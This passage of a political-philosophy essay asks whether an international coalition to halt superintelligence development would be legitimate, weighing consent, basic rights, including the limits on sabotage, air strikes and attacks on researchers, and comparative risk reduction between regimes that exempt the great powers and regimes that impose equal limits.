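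The difference affects who bears the burden of proof. If a government claims only to be preventing a particular disaster, it needs evidence about that particular project, and if the evidence turns out to be wrong, it owes the victims an apology and probably compensation. A government with a right to rule could enforce a general rule without showing that each violation was dangerous. The MIRI draft uses such a rule when it presumes that any unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. A coalition with no right to rule could not justifiably require outsiders to prove their innocence.

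Adams borrows the philosopher A. John Simmons's distinction between the justification of the state and the legitimacy of a particular state. For Simmons, a state is justified if there are strong reasons to prefer having one to anarchy, but that does not settle whether the state that governs you has the right to give you orders. Similarly, even if every government were convinced that superintelligence is deadly and that somebody has to stop people from building it, it would not follow that the United States and China have the right to stop them.

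Buchanan and Keohane's point about coordination is the strongest link between a good reason for prevention and a right to rule. It would apply if prevention worked only as a standing arrangement, with thresholds that everyone knows and inspections that everyone expects. But people would also have to be able to coordinate on the regime, and they might not be able to if most governments resented it.

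The powers could also claim no right to rule and say they were only defending themselves. That position is consistent and close to the deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, but it has drawbacks for them. A country that hid its data centre or bought smuggled chips would do nothing wrong merely by evading the powers' limits. Each act of sabotage would also need its own justification, which would protect the Brazilian weather service, whose model endangers nobody.

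### Agreements without an organisation

Suppose Washington and Beijing signed no treaty but agreed to refuse chips to certain countries and to wreck any project that came too close to superintelligence. It may not be obvious that this arrangement is an institution whose legitimacy can be judged. Buchanan and Keohane describe global governance institutions as bodies that issue rules, publicly attach significant consequences to them, and claim the authority to do so. Their list includes networks of judges and regulators, so an institution doesn't need a headquarters. In an unpublished conference paper, *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, Karlsson Schaffer (2010) observes that theorists usually picture organisations with "an acronym and an office", but he thinks one could raise the same moral questions about less tangible practices.

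The MIRI coalition, with its Council, technical body and published thresholds, clearly qualifies as an institution in this sense. A joint announcement that both powers would act against anyone who trained above 10²⁴ FLOP might qualify too, since it would state a rule and a consequence. But several of the legitimacy conditions would be hard to apply to it. Nobody could judge the powers' integrity, for instance, because they would have declared no procedures to follow, and outsiders who thought the threshold unfair would have nobody to take their objections to. A secret understanding to sabotage other AI projects would not qualify.

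If informality put the powers beyond judgement, they would have a strong incentive to write nothing down. Adams closes this loophole by judging a body on whether its activity violates rights and how that activity relates to its goals, regardless of whether it rules. Adams imagines a purely advisory body so influential that nearly everyone takes its advice, including its advice that women should not work outside the home. Employers will not hire the few women who ignore it. Adams thinks the body's legitimacy is in question even though it commands nobody. The legitimacy of a secret pact to wreck foreign laboratories would be in question for much more obvious reasons.

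### The right to function, and who has it

Like Buchanan and Keohane, Adams starts from the idea that people who disagree need to coordinate on which institutions to support. Adams draws a more modest conclusion than they do, that legitimacy is only the right to function without coercive interference and includes no right to obedience. Hilbrich proposed something similar for a limited class of global institutions, but Adams applies the right to function to every institution, from golf clubs to states.

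An institution's right to function comes from the people in it, who are generally free to take on roles and follow shared rules together. They can lose this protection, as an attacker does, if the institution violates others' rights or culpably risks violating them, though a small wrong is not enough. Adams thinks the mob and the Ku Klux Klan have lost the right to function because they use violence, whereas a golf club with racist membership rules has not, although it deserves condemnation and protest. An institution that is uniquely necessary for a morally mandatory goal has more leeway than one whose goal is optional.

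Adams does not discuss AI, but the view also applies to the laboratory that the great powers want to shut down, which is itself an institution made up of engineers who have chosen to work there. The laboratory starts with its own right to function, and the coalition has to show that it has lost that right.

The coalition could not show this for the Brazilian weather service, whose engineers violate nobody's rights and risk nothing worse than a bad forecast. At the other extreme, a company whose managers believe their next model might kill everyone, but train it anyway to beat a competitor, is culpably risking other people's lives. The hard case is a careful laboratory whose staff have read the arguments about extinction, reasonably think them mistaken, and take precautions. On MIRI's premises, that laboratory endangers everyone. But it is hard to call its staff culpable, and Adams says that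 losing the right generally requires culpability or wrongdoing. To justify stopping the laboratory, a coalition would have to argue that the harm was great enough to override the rights of people who had done nothing wrong. People do accept such arguments in emergencies, as when firefighters demolish a sound house to stop a fire from spreading, but they usually also think the owner deserves compensation.

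Adams also holds that an institution can lose some protections without losing all of them. It might become liable to punishment but keep its right to function, and even when interference is permissible in principle, not every kind is. A laboratory that refused to let anyone check its safety work might therefore forfeit its protection against fines or compulsory inspection, while bombing it would remain wrong.

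This reasoning makes a regime that exempts the great powers look worse. If training a model above some threshold is so reckless that a laboratory in Jakarta loses its right to function, then a laboratory in California or Hangzhou that trains a larger model has presumably lost it too. The powers could reply that their laboratories are safer, which might be true, but they would have to show this to people who have no reason to take their word for it. In a regime with equal limits, the same argument would apply to every project equally.

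Adams's account does not fully cover government projects, because taxpayers who fund a national AI programme have not freely joined it. The programme therefore cannot base its right wholly on voluntary association. Adams also sets aside the question of how states should treat one another, for which the 2006 standard has a more direct test.

### The consent of democracies

The ongoing consent of rights-respecting democracies is required because imposing rules on a democracy without it seems to violate its people's right to govern themselves. That right is not absolute, since a majority vote to persecute a minority does not protect the state from sanctions or even intervention.

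China is not a democracy, so its support cannot help meet this condition, even though the coalition might need China to work. Its membership does not disqualify the coalition either, because the standard allows undemocratic members as long as the democracies consent. The coalition would therefore have the consent of only one democracy at its founding, with dozens outside the Executive Council. If most of them signed the treaty and kept reaffirming it, the condition could still be met without their having seats. Scher and colleagues expect nearly every state to sign, so the equal-limits regime could plausibly meet the condition eventually, but not at its founding.

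The exceptions that Buchanan and Keohane allow would do little to help a regime that most democracies rejected. The exception for democracies that prefer to stay out covers only a few. The exception for a democracy waging an unjust war looks more promising, since a defender of the AI regime might extend it to a democracy racing towards superintelligence. The comparison is fair if the danger is as great as MIRI thinks. But third parties can often judge whether a war is unjust by rules they already accept, such as the ban on invading a neighbour, and no comparable agreement exists about superintelligence. If the regime's founders could dismiss objectors by declaring their projects dangerous, the consent condition would never constrain them.

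A plan published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative would test this. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose that "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and resources but too little scale to compete alone, build frontier models together. (Adrien Abecassis, of the Paris Peace Forum, is not the Abecassis who worked on the MIRI draft.) They estimate that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent, and project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028.

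Abecassis and colleagues argue that bridge powers without an AI project of their own must choose between dependency and weakness. If these countries rely on American or Chinese systems, the suppliers could copy their data, or restrict or cut off the service. If they do without, the leading states may pull far ahead of them in economic and military power. The proposed partnership would pool members' chips, researchers and specialised data, with a few core facilities and shared licensing, somewhat as European countries pooled their physicists at CERN. It is meant to develop AI responsibly and transparently, increase members' military strength and prevent "unilateral rule-setting by the U.S. or China".

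The MIRI limits would rule this project out. Jupiter, a German supercomputer that the blueprint counts among the available resources, has 24,000 processors. If each performs about as well as an H100, Jupiter could reach the prohibited 10²⁴ operations in roughly half a day.

Suppose a dozen democracies have voted through their parliaments to fund the project, and the coalition then orders them to stop. An exempt-powers regime could offer them almost no justification. They started the project because they feared that the two leading states would make rules for everyone else, and the order would confirm that fear. Their refusal would be a considered decision by a large group of democracies, which is what the consent condition exists to protect.

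An equal-limits regime would have a better case. If the United States and China also stopped, they could not use the next generation of AI to pull further ahead, and other states would be less threatened by being weaker. The bridge powers would still be dependent, because they would have to rent the existing models that the two powers kept. The coalition could partly address this by guaranteeing access on published terms. I expect some of these democracies would accept such an offer and others would refuse, so whether the regime meets the condition would depend on how many refusals the condition allows.

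### Consent from countries that need the chips

Buchanan and Keohane also hold that consent must be substantially voluntary to confer legitimacy, though they concede that people can reasonably disagree about how voluntary is voluntary enough. As acknowledged in the blueprint's notes, the plan assumes continued access to advanced hardware, much of which American companies sell. The United States could therefore stop the project by withholding hardware, without taking action against any data centre. It could also offer chips for permitted uses in exchange for a signature. A government that signed on those terms might have been persuaded by the arguments about extinction, or it might just need the chips for its hospitals.

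Restricting chip sales to a country that refuses inspections is not really a way of pressuring it. Nobody can check what the country does with its chips, so selling it a great many would defeat the purpose of the regime. Banning its officials from travelling does nothing to keep track of its chips and only makes refusal harder. The more the consequences of staying out consist of penalties like visa bans, the less a signature counts as consent.

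Voluntariness also depends on a country's alternatives. Bridge powers with a working project of their own could refuse to stop, so their agreement would count for a lot. If the coalition first suppressed the project and then invited its members to sign, it would have removed the alternative that could have made their consent meaningful. Unfortunately, anyone who fears superintelligence will want an agreement before such projects get far. The coalition could reduce this conflict by promising medical and other finished AI services even to countries that declined to sign, so that refusing the treaty would not deprive their hospitals of those services.

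### How to count democracies, and what protects everyone else

Karlsson Schaffer asks why Buchanan and Keohane still require democratic consent. He argues that if weak states' lack of choice and voters' limited control over officials are serious enough to make consent insufficient, they also undermine the case for making it necessary. The objection is a serious one, but it overlooks how much more outsiders learn about whether a government thinks the institution has a right to rule when it refuses despite pressure than when it accepts under pressure, which shows them little. So even compromised consent is worth requiring, mainly because the requirement gives refusals formal weight.

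Weighting the refusals is harder. Karlsson Schaffer points out that the 2006 standard does not settle whether India and Iceland should count equally or in proportion to their populations, although India has more than 3,000 times as many people. It also does not settle whether democracy is all or nothing, or whether more democratic states should count for more. Suppose that forty small democracies without an AI industry endorse the regime while India, France and Brazil reject it. The regime then has overwhelming consent if each state counts equally, but not if states are weighted by population.

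One might instead give more weight to the consent of the countries that the regime would restrain, since it is easy to agree to a ban on something you were never going to do. That seems closer to the purpose of consent, which is to protect people from rules that others impose on them. But giving these countries too much weight would let those most eager to build superintelligence veto the regime. A reasonable middle position is to require consent from a good share of the democracies that could otherwise have built advanced AI, but not from all of them.

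None of this helps people in countries that are not democracies. Vietnam would have no say under the condition as Buchanan and Keohane state it. Karlsson Schaffer thinks they were too quick to dismiss a requirement that all states consent. In his view, state consent has traditionally been a buffer against "Melian power politics". The phrase refers to Melos, a Greek island that Athens destroyed for refusing to submit, after telling its leaders that the strong do what they can. A small state that great powers cannot bully may be better able to develop democratic government, so even someone who cares only about individuals could have a reason to protect it.

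Karlsson Schaffer also considers it highly contentious that weak states are better off inside institutions than outside them, and notes that some institutions represent weak states unequally or not at all. The MIRI coalition, with its two-member Council, would be a clear example.

The coalition could meet part of this worry by agreeing, for instance, not to act against projects in non-member countries until two-thirds of all states, including most democracies, had ratified the treaty. That would stop Washington and Beijing from imposing the regime by themselves without letting a single dictatorship, such as Vietnam, block it. But ratification by well over a hundred states might take longer than the couple of years that Scher and colleagues estimate a pause by the two powers alone would gain.

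## Minimal moral acceptability: which means of suppression violate basic rights

Even a coalition with near-universal ratification would have to meet the condition of minimal moral acceptability, which limits how it may enforce its rules. The condition forbids an institution to persist in serious injustice, above all in violating the least disputed human rights. Buchanan and Keohane name three: physical security; liberty, which includes at least freedom from slavery, servitude and forced occupations; and subsistence, or having enough to live on.

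### Interests, rights and persistence

Buchanan and Keohane build on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who sees a right as a set of duties and entitlements that protects someone's interest. To establish a right, one has to identify an interest, show that it is important enough to impose a duty on others, explain why they owe that duty to the right holder, and show that fulfilling it would make the interest much safer. The right not to be bombed easily meets these conditions. The second condition is difficult to meet for a supposed right to train very large AI models, because people who want such a model for translation or tutoring could usually use someone else's.

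On this account, human rights protect basic interests against the standard threats of the time. These threats change over time, even though the interests do not. Once a society has police and courts, officials can lock up the wrong person, so physical security then requires due process. An international body that could have scientists arrested or put out of work would be a new threat of the same sort, and people would need similar protection from it.

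Buchanan and Keohane do not define "persist", but the word seems to allow that an institution can do something terrible and recover. Suppose the coalition bombs a data centre on bad intelligence and kills a night guard. It has committed a serious injustice, but it does not persist in it if it admits the mistake and stops relying on that kind of intelligence. If it keeps bombing on equally poor evidence, it is persisting, even though each strike kills different people in a different country. A standing policy can also wrong people between attacks. An engineer who knows she is on a list of targets has lost much of her security before anyone fires at her.

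The coalition would share responsibility for any violence it left to its members. Article XII of the MIRI draft lets each party take "Protective Actions" on its own initiative and commits the others not to retaliate if the action is measured. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards, but it acts by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. If either kept violating rights under this article, the regime would also be persisting in those violations.

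### Refusing chips and imposing sanctions

Refusing to sell a country AI chips does not injure, enslave or starve anyone, so the coalition could do so for decades without violating the three rights. But the draft also bars members from selling non-members other advanced chips unless the coalition's technical body authorises the sale. Scher and colleagues add that members could, if necessary, stop non-members from renting AI chips remotely or using AI models through online interfaces. These measures could affect hospitals, which need computers for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. A country that could not replace the computers in its intensive care units would have a complaint about its patients' physical security as well as about trade.

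Economic sanctions are less direct than an air strike but can hurt more people. In the 1990s the UN kept Iraq under sanctions, partly to make Saddam Hussein give up his supposed weapons of mass destruction. The Oil-for-Food Program let Iraq sell oil to pay for food imports. Buchanan and Keohane explain that it was meant to prevent malnutrition and to counter Iraqi propaganda blaming the UN for the deaths of hundreds of thousands of children. Whatever the true death toll, sanctions that keep a population short of food violate the right to subsistence. An AI coalition would need to exempt food, medicine and medical equipment from the start.

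Asset freezes on named people affect far fewer people, but they can still do serious harm. Buchanan and Keohane cite the Security Council's blacklists as an example of global rules harming individuals. If a committee froze a programmer's bank account because she shared a name with someone else, she might be unable to buy food, and she would need a quick way to prove the mistake.

### Sabotage of systems that other people use

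Secretly ruining a training run mostly wastes the developer's money, which none of the three rights protects. Sabotage can also be narrow. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the program that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, reportedly the work of the United States and Israel. But some methods would do more harm to people. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that insiders, some of them "extorted", might tamper with a model's weights or training data. Threatening an engineer's family to make her cooperate violates the family's right to security, whatever happens to the model.

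If hackers quietly degrade a training run, the developers may unknowingly release the flawed model, and a hospital may use it to check prescriptions. Crashing the run would be safer for patients, but the developers would then probably realise that somebody had attacked them.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that when subtle methods are not enough, states may turn to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling systems or on nearby power plants. A commercial data centre may keep a hospital's patient records in the same building as the targeted training run, and overheating could stop both. An attack on a power plant is worse, because the plant also supplies homes, water pumps and hospital wards. A blackout could kill people who had never heard of the AI project. The danger would last for months if the attack destroyed equipment that took that long to replace.

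Military targets and public utilities can also share a site. New Lines Magazine's *US-Israeli Attacks on Iran Show a Pattern of Double-Tap Strikes* reports that on March 16, 2026, the Israeli military announced it had struck an Iranian "intelligence command center" that it said was in the same compound as Tehran's regional electric company.

Article XII requires members to minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", so the mission comes first. It also requires Protective Actions to be proportionate, but proportionality rules out very little when the alternative is extinction. If a project has a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths, and a planner could call blacking out a city proportionate. To meet the rights condition, the coalition would need limits that stay fixed however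 great it thinks the danger is, such as a flat ban on attacking power plants, water systems and the computers that hospitals depend on.

### Strikes on data centres

An air strike on a data centre threatens the physical security of technicians, guards and neighbours. The coalition could reduce the danger by giving a few hours' warning, which would let people leave but not let anyone move thousands of servers, so the strike would still destroy the chips. Warning would work less well once a dangerous model existed, because somebody could carry a copy of its weights out of the building. But if training was unfinished, the coalition would have little excuse for killing the staff without warning.

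The quality of the evidence also matters. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent for Protective Actions. *Legal Aspects of Attacks on Iranian Nuclear Facilities*, from the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, argues that the strikes were unlawful because the mere possibility that a state is pursuing nuclear weapons is not an imminent armed attack. It adds that the United States and Iran were still negotiating at the time.

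Scher and colleagues would allow Protective Actions only on "credible evidence" and, outside emergencies, only after other measures such as sanctions. The draft presumes that unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. That presumption might be reasonable grounds for an inspection, but a coalition that repeatedly killed people on the basis of it would be persisting in serious injustice.

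### Detaining and killing researchers

Researchers are tempting targets because there are few of them and because destroying chips does not remove what they know. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and mention a common belief that the group critical to the most advanced models probably numbers in the hundreds.

The draft requires each member to punish banned research at home, with penalties that Scher and colleagues say may need to be severe. They suggest that governments explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Imprisoning someone after a fair trial for breaking a published law does not by itself violate any of the three rights, and states already imprison people for disclosing nuclear secrets. Seizing a foreign researcher who has broken no law that binds her is much harder to defend.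 Scher and colleagues' precedents for controlling research include the Alsos Mission, in which Britain and the United States captured German nuclear scientists near the end of the Second World War. The war gave some justification for those captures, but a coalition that seized Indonesian engineers in peacetime would be kidnapping them.

American and Chinese officials would also interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics. Under the draft, the researcher's home state "may" oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. Someone who had fled China and now had to face Chinese officials should be able to insist on that oversight.

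Neither proposal recommends killing researchers, and the Protective Actions Scher and colleagues list all target AI projects' computers and facilities. But they do not present the list as complete, and the Israeli campaign they cite for its attacks on facilities also killed scientists. TRT World's *Who are the top Iranian military officials and nuclear scientists killed in Israel's recent attacks?* reports that the Israeli army said it had killed nine, while Reuters counted at least 14. One of the scientists was president of the Islamic Azad University, and another headed the nuclear engineering faculty at Shahid Beheshti University.

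The Washington Post reported that Israeli analysts had listed Iran's 100 most important nuclear scientists, cut the list to about a dozen, and compiled files on each man's movements and home. The newspaper and the investigative group Bellingcat verified 71 civilian casualties in five of the strikes, about 14 per strike. The Jerusalem Post, summarising the investigation, reports all 71 as deaths and says one strike killed ten civilians, including a two-month-old baby.

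The killings resumed when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. *Before winding down the war* (Salem and Shalev 2026, CNN) describes the funeral of Mohammad Reza Kia. The reporters could learn little about him except that he had published a few research papers and had been a doctoral candidate in nuclear engineering from 2010 to 2017. An Israeli security source told them that the targets included scientists, laboratory staff "and also the ranks that could replace them". If that is accurate, the killings were a standing practice that partly targeted people for what they might do later.

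A state that kills experts tends to make a practice of it, because knowledge is hard to eliminate. Nicole Grajewski, who teaches at Sciences Po in Paris, told Salem and Shalev that Iran could in theory build a weapon within one to two years if the war stopped. A state that kills scientists to prevent this therefore has a reason to kill more of them.

Lawyers disagree about whether the scientists were lawful targets. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Reactor* contrasts guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which treats scientists as taking part only indirectly, with the American view that those in key positions in weapons programmes are "quasi-combatants" whom an enemy may be entitled to attack. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE defends the killings on the ground that the scientists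 were using exceptional expertise specifically to deploy nuclear weapons against Israel. Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* assumes for the sake of analysis that the scientists played a significant part in the rapid development of a nuclear weapon by a party to an armed conflict.

These arguments would not justify killing the staff of a commercial AI laboratory in a country at peace. Even on MIRI's premises, the staff would have no intention of attacking anybody and would be endangering everyone by building something they wrongly thought was safe. A regime that made a practice of killing such people would fail the rights condition even by the reasoning JUSTICE uses to defend the killings in Iran. Engineers on a military AI programme in wartime would be a harder case.

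### Forbidding a line of research

The draft bans or controls research on making general-purpose AI much more capable, training it in ways that evade the limits, and designing better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, remains legal. None of the three rights covers freedom of research. Liberty includes freedom from forced occupations, but forbidding a chemist to make nerve gas does not force her into another occupation. Similarly, a computer scientist barred from improving training algorithms could still do most of computer science.

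There is a respectable case for counting the ban as a rights violation anyway. Members must not fund, teach or publish banned research, and teaching and publishing are speech, which the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects. The coalition's technical body could also redraw the line between permitted and banned work, subject to the Council's veto. Buchanan and Keohane accept that the list of human rights can change as new threats appear, and a small international body that decides what people may teach might be such a threat. The ban could also protect the regime from criticism, since someone who believed the danger was exaggerated might need to run a forbidden experiment to prove it.

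American law already has a similar restriction. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive* from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether this rule violates freedom of speech.

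A ban that covers only technical methods does not seem to violate the least disputed rights, though many people would reasonably consider it unjust. Jailing people for arguing in public that the limits are too strict would violate their right to physical security, which on Buchanan and Keohane's account includes protection from abuse by the police and courts.

### Whether the regime must share AI's benefits

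A country that may not build advanced AI could reasonably ask for a share of what AI produces. If the coalition's members had a model that could diagnose tuberculosis from the sound of a cough, they could presumably afford to give everybody access, and it might seem to follow that they must.

Buchanan and Keohane call this kind of inference "duty dumping", which means arbitrarily assuming that an institution has a duty because it has the resources and nobody else is doing the job. Duty dumping distracts people from working out how to divide the burden fairly among everyone who could help, and it can make a failure to help look like an injustice serious enough to destroy an institution's legitimacy. So the coalition would not owe the world its AI merely because its members had plenty of it.

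But a restricted country can make the better argument that the coalition prevented it from building its own AI. A man who owns a well may have no special duty to supply the next village, but if he forbids the villagers to dig their own, he becomes responsible for their thirst. That responsibility is not arbitrary, because it comes from what he did to them and would exist even if he were poor.

This responsibility is also limited. The well owner owes the villagers only water, and the coalition would owe a country replacements only for what the ban had taken from it. Failing to provide them would breach minimal moral acceptability only if lives or subsistence depended on them. A country that could not have trained the tuberculosis model anyway may deserve access to it for other reasons, but the ban would not have deprived that country of the model.

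In an equal-limits regime, the powers may have no advanced medical AI to share, because they have also stopped developing it. People might still die because nobody had discovered the treatments they needed, and that harm matters when asking whether the regime does more good than the alternatives. In an exempt-powers regime, the members might have treatments discovered by systems that they forbade others to build. Withholding those treatments while people died would be a serious and ongoing injustice.

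Scher and colleagues would use access to AI infrastructure as an incentive to join the coalition. This seems fair for most services, but the coalition should not make access to life-saving ones conditional on joining when its own restrictions have removed the alternative.

### Who decided on the three rights

Karlsson Schaffer objects that the condition lacks a plausible foundation. Buchanan and Keohane support their list of rights by reporting that philosophers who base human rights on basic interests agree about it. They deny that the consent of states settles legitimacy, so they cannot just adopt the rights that governments accept. Karlsson Schaffer writes that they seem instead to appeal to the authority of "a small clique of philosophers". He adds that people disagree about whether an institution has violated somebody's rights, and even about whether it makes sense to talk of human rights.

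In a footnote, he suggests that appealing to international human rights courts or to the wider practice of human rights might be more plausible, and the best reply to him starts from that suggestion. The three rights do not depend on philosophers' arguments, because murder and slavery are crimes almost everywhere and hardly any government openly defends starving civilians. The American and Chinese governments disagree about free speech and elections, but both could accept a list that omits them, which is useful in a regime they would have to run together. The omission also suits governments that dislike criticism, which is a weakness of so short a list.

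His point about applying the rights is harder to answer. Defenders of the killings in Iran claim that the scientists had lost a civilian's protection, and agreement on a right to physical security does not settle whether they had. An AI regime could settle the equivalent question in advance by stating in the treaty that AI researchers are civilians whom no member may attack, whoever employs them.

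### What the regime would have to give up

Denying AI chips is minimally acceptable, and so is a narrow research ban that members enforce through fair trials. Killing researchers, kidnapping, extortion and attacks on power plants are not, because each directly violates someone's security or liberty and no procedure would make it acceptable as a regular practice.

Whether sanctions, sabotage and air strikes violate basic rights depends on safeguards. Sanctions need humanitarian exemptions. Saboteurs would have to leave alone any systems that patients rely on, and should not let a corrupted model go into use. Before a strike, the coalition would need evidence about the particular project and would have to warn the people in the building. All three would also require some form of review and compensation for people the coalition harmed by mistake.

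While advanced AI takes thousands of specialised chips, a coalition can stop a project by acting against its equipment, and could renounce violence against researchers without becoming much less effective. Scher and colleagues warn that if algorithms keep improving at their past rate, ordinary consumer computers will eventually be enough to train dangerous systems. Seizing chips would then achieve little, and the coalition would have to watch, and perhaps threaten, individual people. That gives it a reason to enforce the research ban while it can still do so by ordinary legal means.

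## Comparative benefit: whether anything feasible would do better

A coalition that renounced kidnapping and attacks on power plants would still have to give people a reason to comply. For Buchanan and Keohane, the main reason is that an institution provides benefits people could not get without it. They call this condition, comparative benefit, relatively straightforward, but it is harder to apply to a regime that stops other countries' AI projects. Nobody has measured the danger the regime would prevent, and the great powers' own projects may be more dangerous than the ones they would stop.

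### What counts as a better alternative

An institution's legitimacy comes into question if another institution would do better, but the alternative has to meet four qualifications:

- It must provide significantly greater benefits. A slightly quicker inspectorate would not count against the coalition.
- It must be feasible. A world government that everyone obeyed might control AI very well, but nobody can set one up.
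- People must be able to reach it without excessive transition costs. Replacing the coalition might, for example, leave AI chips uninspected for a year.
- It must be minimally acceptable morally. A government that prevented dangerous AI by imprisoning every programmer would not qualify.

Buchanan and Keohane set the bar low on purpose, because they warn against confusing legitimacy with perfect efficiency and think stability is valuable in itself. But if an institution could become much more effective and persistently fails to, people have grounds to suspect that its leaders are grossly incompetent or don't much care about its goal. Their example is the UN Commission on Human Rights, which had lost its credibility by 2006 because its members included notorious human rights abusers such as Libya, which took the chair in 2003.

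An exempt-powers regime would invite the same suspicion. Its leaders would say they wanted to prevent a catastrophe, and limiting their own companies would be one obvious way to reduce the risk further. If they kept refusing to do so, outsiders could fairly conclude that they cared more about staying ahead.

It is less clear what "feasible" means when the institution's own members are the obstacle. Suppose a UN agency could control AI better than the two powers could, but only if the United States joined, and the United States refuses. The powers might then claim to meet the condition because nothing better is feasible, but they would be relying on an obstacle that one of them created. It seems fairer to ask what would be feasible if the powers were willing, since they are the ones asking others to obey. Another country's unwillingness, such as India's if it would never admit foreign inspectors,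 is a real obstacle that the powers did not create.

Each power could also truthfully say that it cannot make the other one willing. That would be a reasonable excuse if they were rivals that barely talked, but it is a poor one when they cooperate closely enough to police everybody else.

The qualification about transition costs favours whatever institution already exists. Once the coalition had inspectors in hundreds of data centres, replacing it would be risky even if another body would have been better from the start. So the comparison is fairest before anyone founds the regime. The founders could keep the comparison fair afterwards by designing the system so that another body could take over the chip records and inspectors.

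### Counting the risk

Let *g* be the risk of catastrophe from the great powers' own AI projects and *o* the risk from outside projects, both in percentage points over the next ten years. With no regime, the total risk is about *g* + *o*. (The sum is slightly too high because both could happen, but the difference is too small to matter. Independent risks of 7 and 3 per cent, for example, combine to 9.8 per cent.) Let *r* be the share of a risk that a regime removes, and *c* the risk of catastrophic conflict that it adds.

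An exempt-powers regime acts only on outside projects, so it lowers total risk by *r·o* − *c*. An equal-limits regime acts on everyone's projects, so it lowers total risk by *r*(*g* + *o*) − *c*. If *r* and *c* are the same for both, the equal-limits regime lowers risk by *r·g* more, which is the risk the powers could have removed by limiting themselves.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose *g* is 7 points, *o* is 3, *r* is two-thirds and *c* is 1. The exempt-powers regime removes two points of outside risk and adds one of conflict, so total risk falls from 10 to 9. The equal-limits regime removes 6.7 points and adds one, leaving 4.3. Now suppose a universal agency, in which every state has a say, would halve all the risks and add only half a point of conflict, because fewer countries would resent it. Total risk would then be 5.5.

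The powers could also limit themselves and leave everyone else alone. This would remove two-thirds of *g* and add no conflict. The table gives the total risk for each arrangement, first with most of the danger in the powers' own projects and then with the two figures swapped.

| Arrangement | *g* = 7, *o* = 3 | *g* = 3, *o* = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| No regime | 10 | 10 |
| Exempt-powers regime | 9 | 6.3 |
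| Equal-limits regime | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Universal agency | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| The powers limit only themselves | 5.3 | 8 |

With most of the risk in the powers' own projects, the exempt-powers regime clearly fails the condition because three alternatives would leave far less risk. The equal-limits regime passes because no alternative does better.

Even if no universal agency is feasible, the exempt-powers regime fails, because the equal-limits regime would still leave less than half as much risk. The exempt-powers regime passes only if the powers cannot be brought to limit themselves at all, so that the choice is between that regime, with a risk of 9, and no regime, with a risk of 10. Even then, one more point of conflict risk would make it no better than no regime.

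If *g* is 3 and *o* is 7, the exempt-powers regime becomes a serious option. It lowers the risk by 3.7 points compared with no regime, only 0.8 points less than the universal agency does. It is hard to say whether the agency is "significantly" better. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, 0.8 points amounts to more than 60 million expected deaths, but nobody can estimate these risks to within a point or show that the difference is real. With this *r* and *c*, the exempt-powers regime would beat the agency only if outside projects made up more than 8.25 of the 10 points, and it would never beat equal limits.

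The equal-limits regime's lead over the agency is also fragile. It depends on the assumption that two powers acting together would enforce limits better than a body in which everyone votes. If the powers removed 55 per cent of the risk instead of 67, the regime and the agency would tie.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out the benefits of AI. A regime that stops all advanced AI gives up medicines and wealth that the powers could keep developing if they were exempt. This is the best argument for the exemption. In the first version of the example, though, equal limits reduce the risk by 4.7 percentage points more than the exemption does, so anyone who prefers the exemption for this reason must think the benefits are worth an additional 4.7 per cent chance of catastrophe. Someone with a disease that AI might cure could reasonably accept that risk for herself, but it is harder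 to see how she could accept it for everyone else.

The formula also treats *g* and *o* as fixed, when each depends on the other. While the two powers race ahead, they will probably be the first to build any system dangerous enough to end the world, so stopping slower projects prevents little. If the powers stop, the others catch up, which Scher and colleagues expect to take only a couple of years. Suppose the powers' restraint raised *o* from 3 to 6. If the powers limited only themselves, 8.3 points of risk would remain, and suppressing outside projects as well would reduce this to 5.3. So suppression might remove three points of risk if the powers had stopped, compared with one if they had not.

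That result gives the equal-limits version a reason to restrain outsiders, because otherwise its members' own limits would let someone else win the race. It also means that the exempt-powers version would coerce people when doing so was least useful.

Finally, *r* would fall over time if better algorithms weakened the ceiling on computing power. The research ban is meant to prevent this. Scher and colleagues note that progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. If some research continued despite the ban, the regime would keep imposing the same burdens on outsiders while doing less and less good.

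### Evidence on outside projects

Nobody can measure *o* directly. The nearest evidence is how far the best open-weight models trail the best private ones, because people in any country can build on open-weight models.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the most capable closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private, by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. That is similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and up from three months and about 7 points in an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

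The four-month estimate may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. This might be because developers can tune a model to do well on a test they have seen. If the same held for Epoch's index, the true lag would be closer to eight months, which is still short compared with the years it might take to negotiate a regime.

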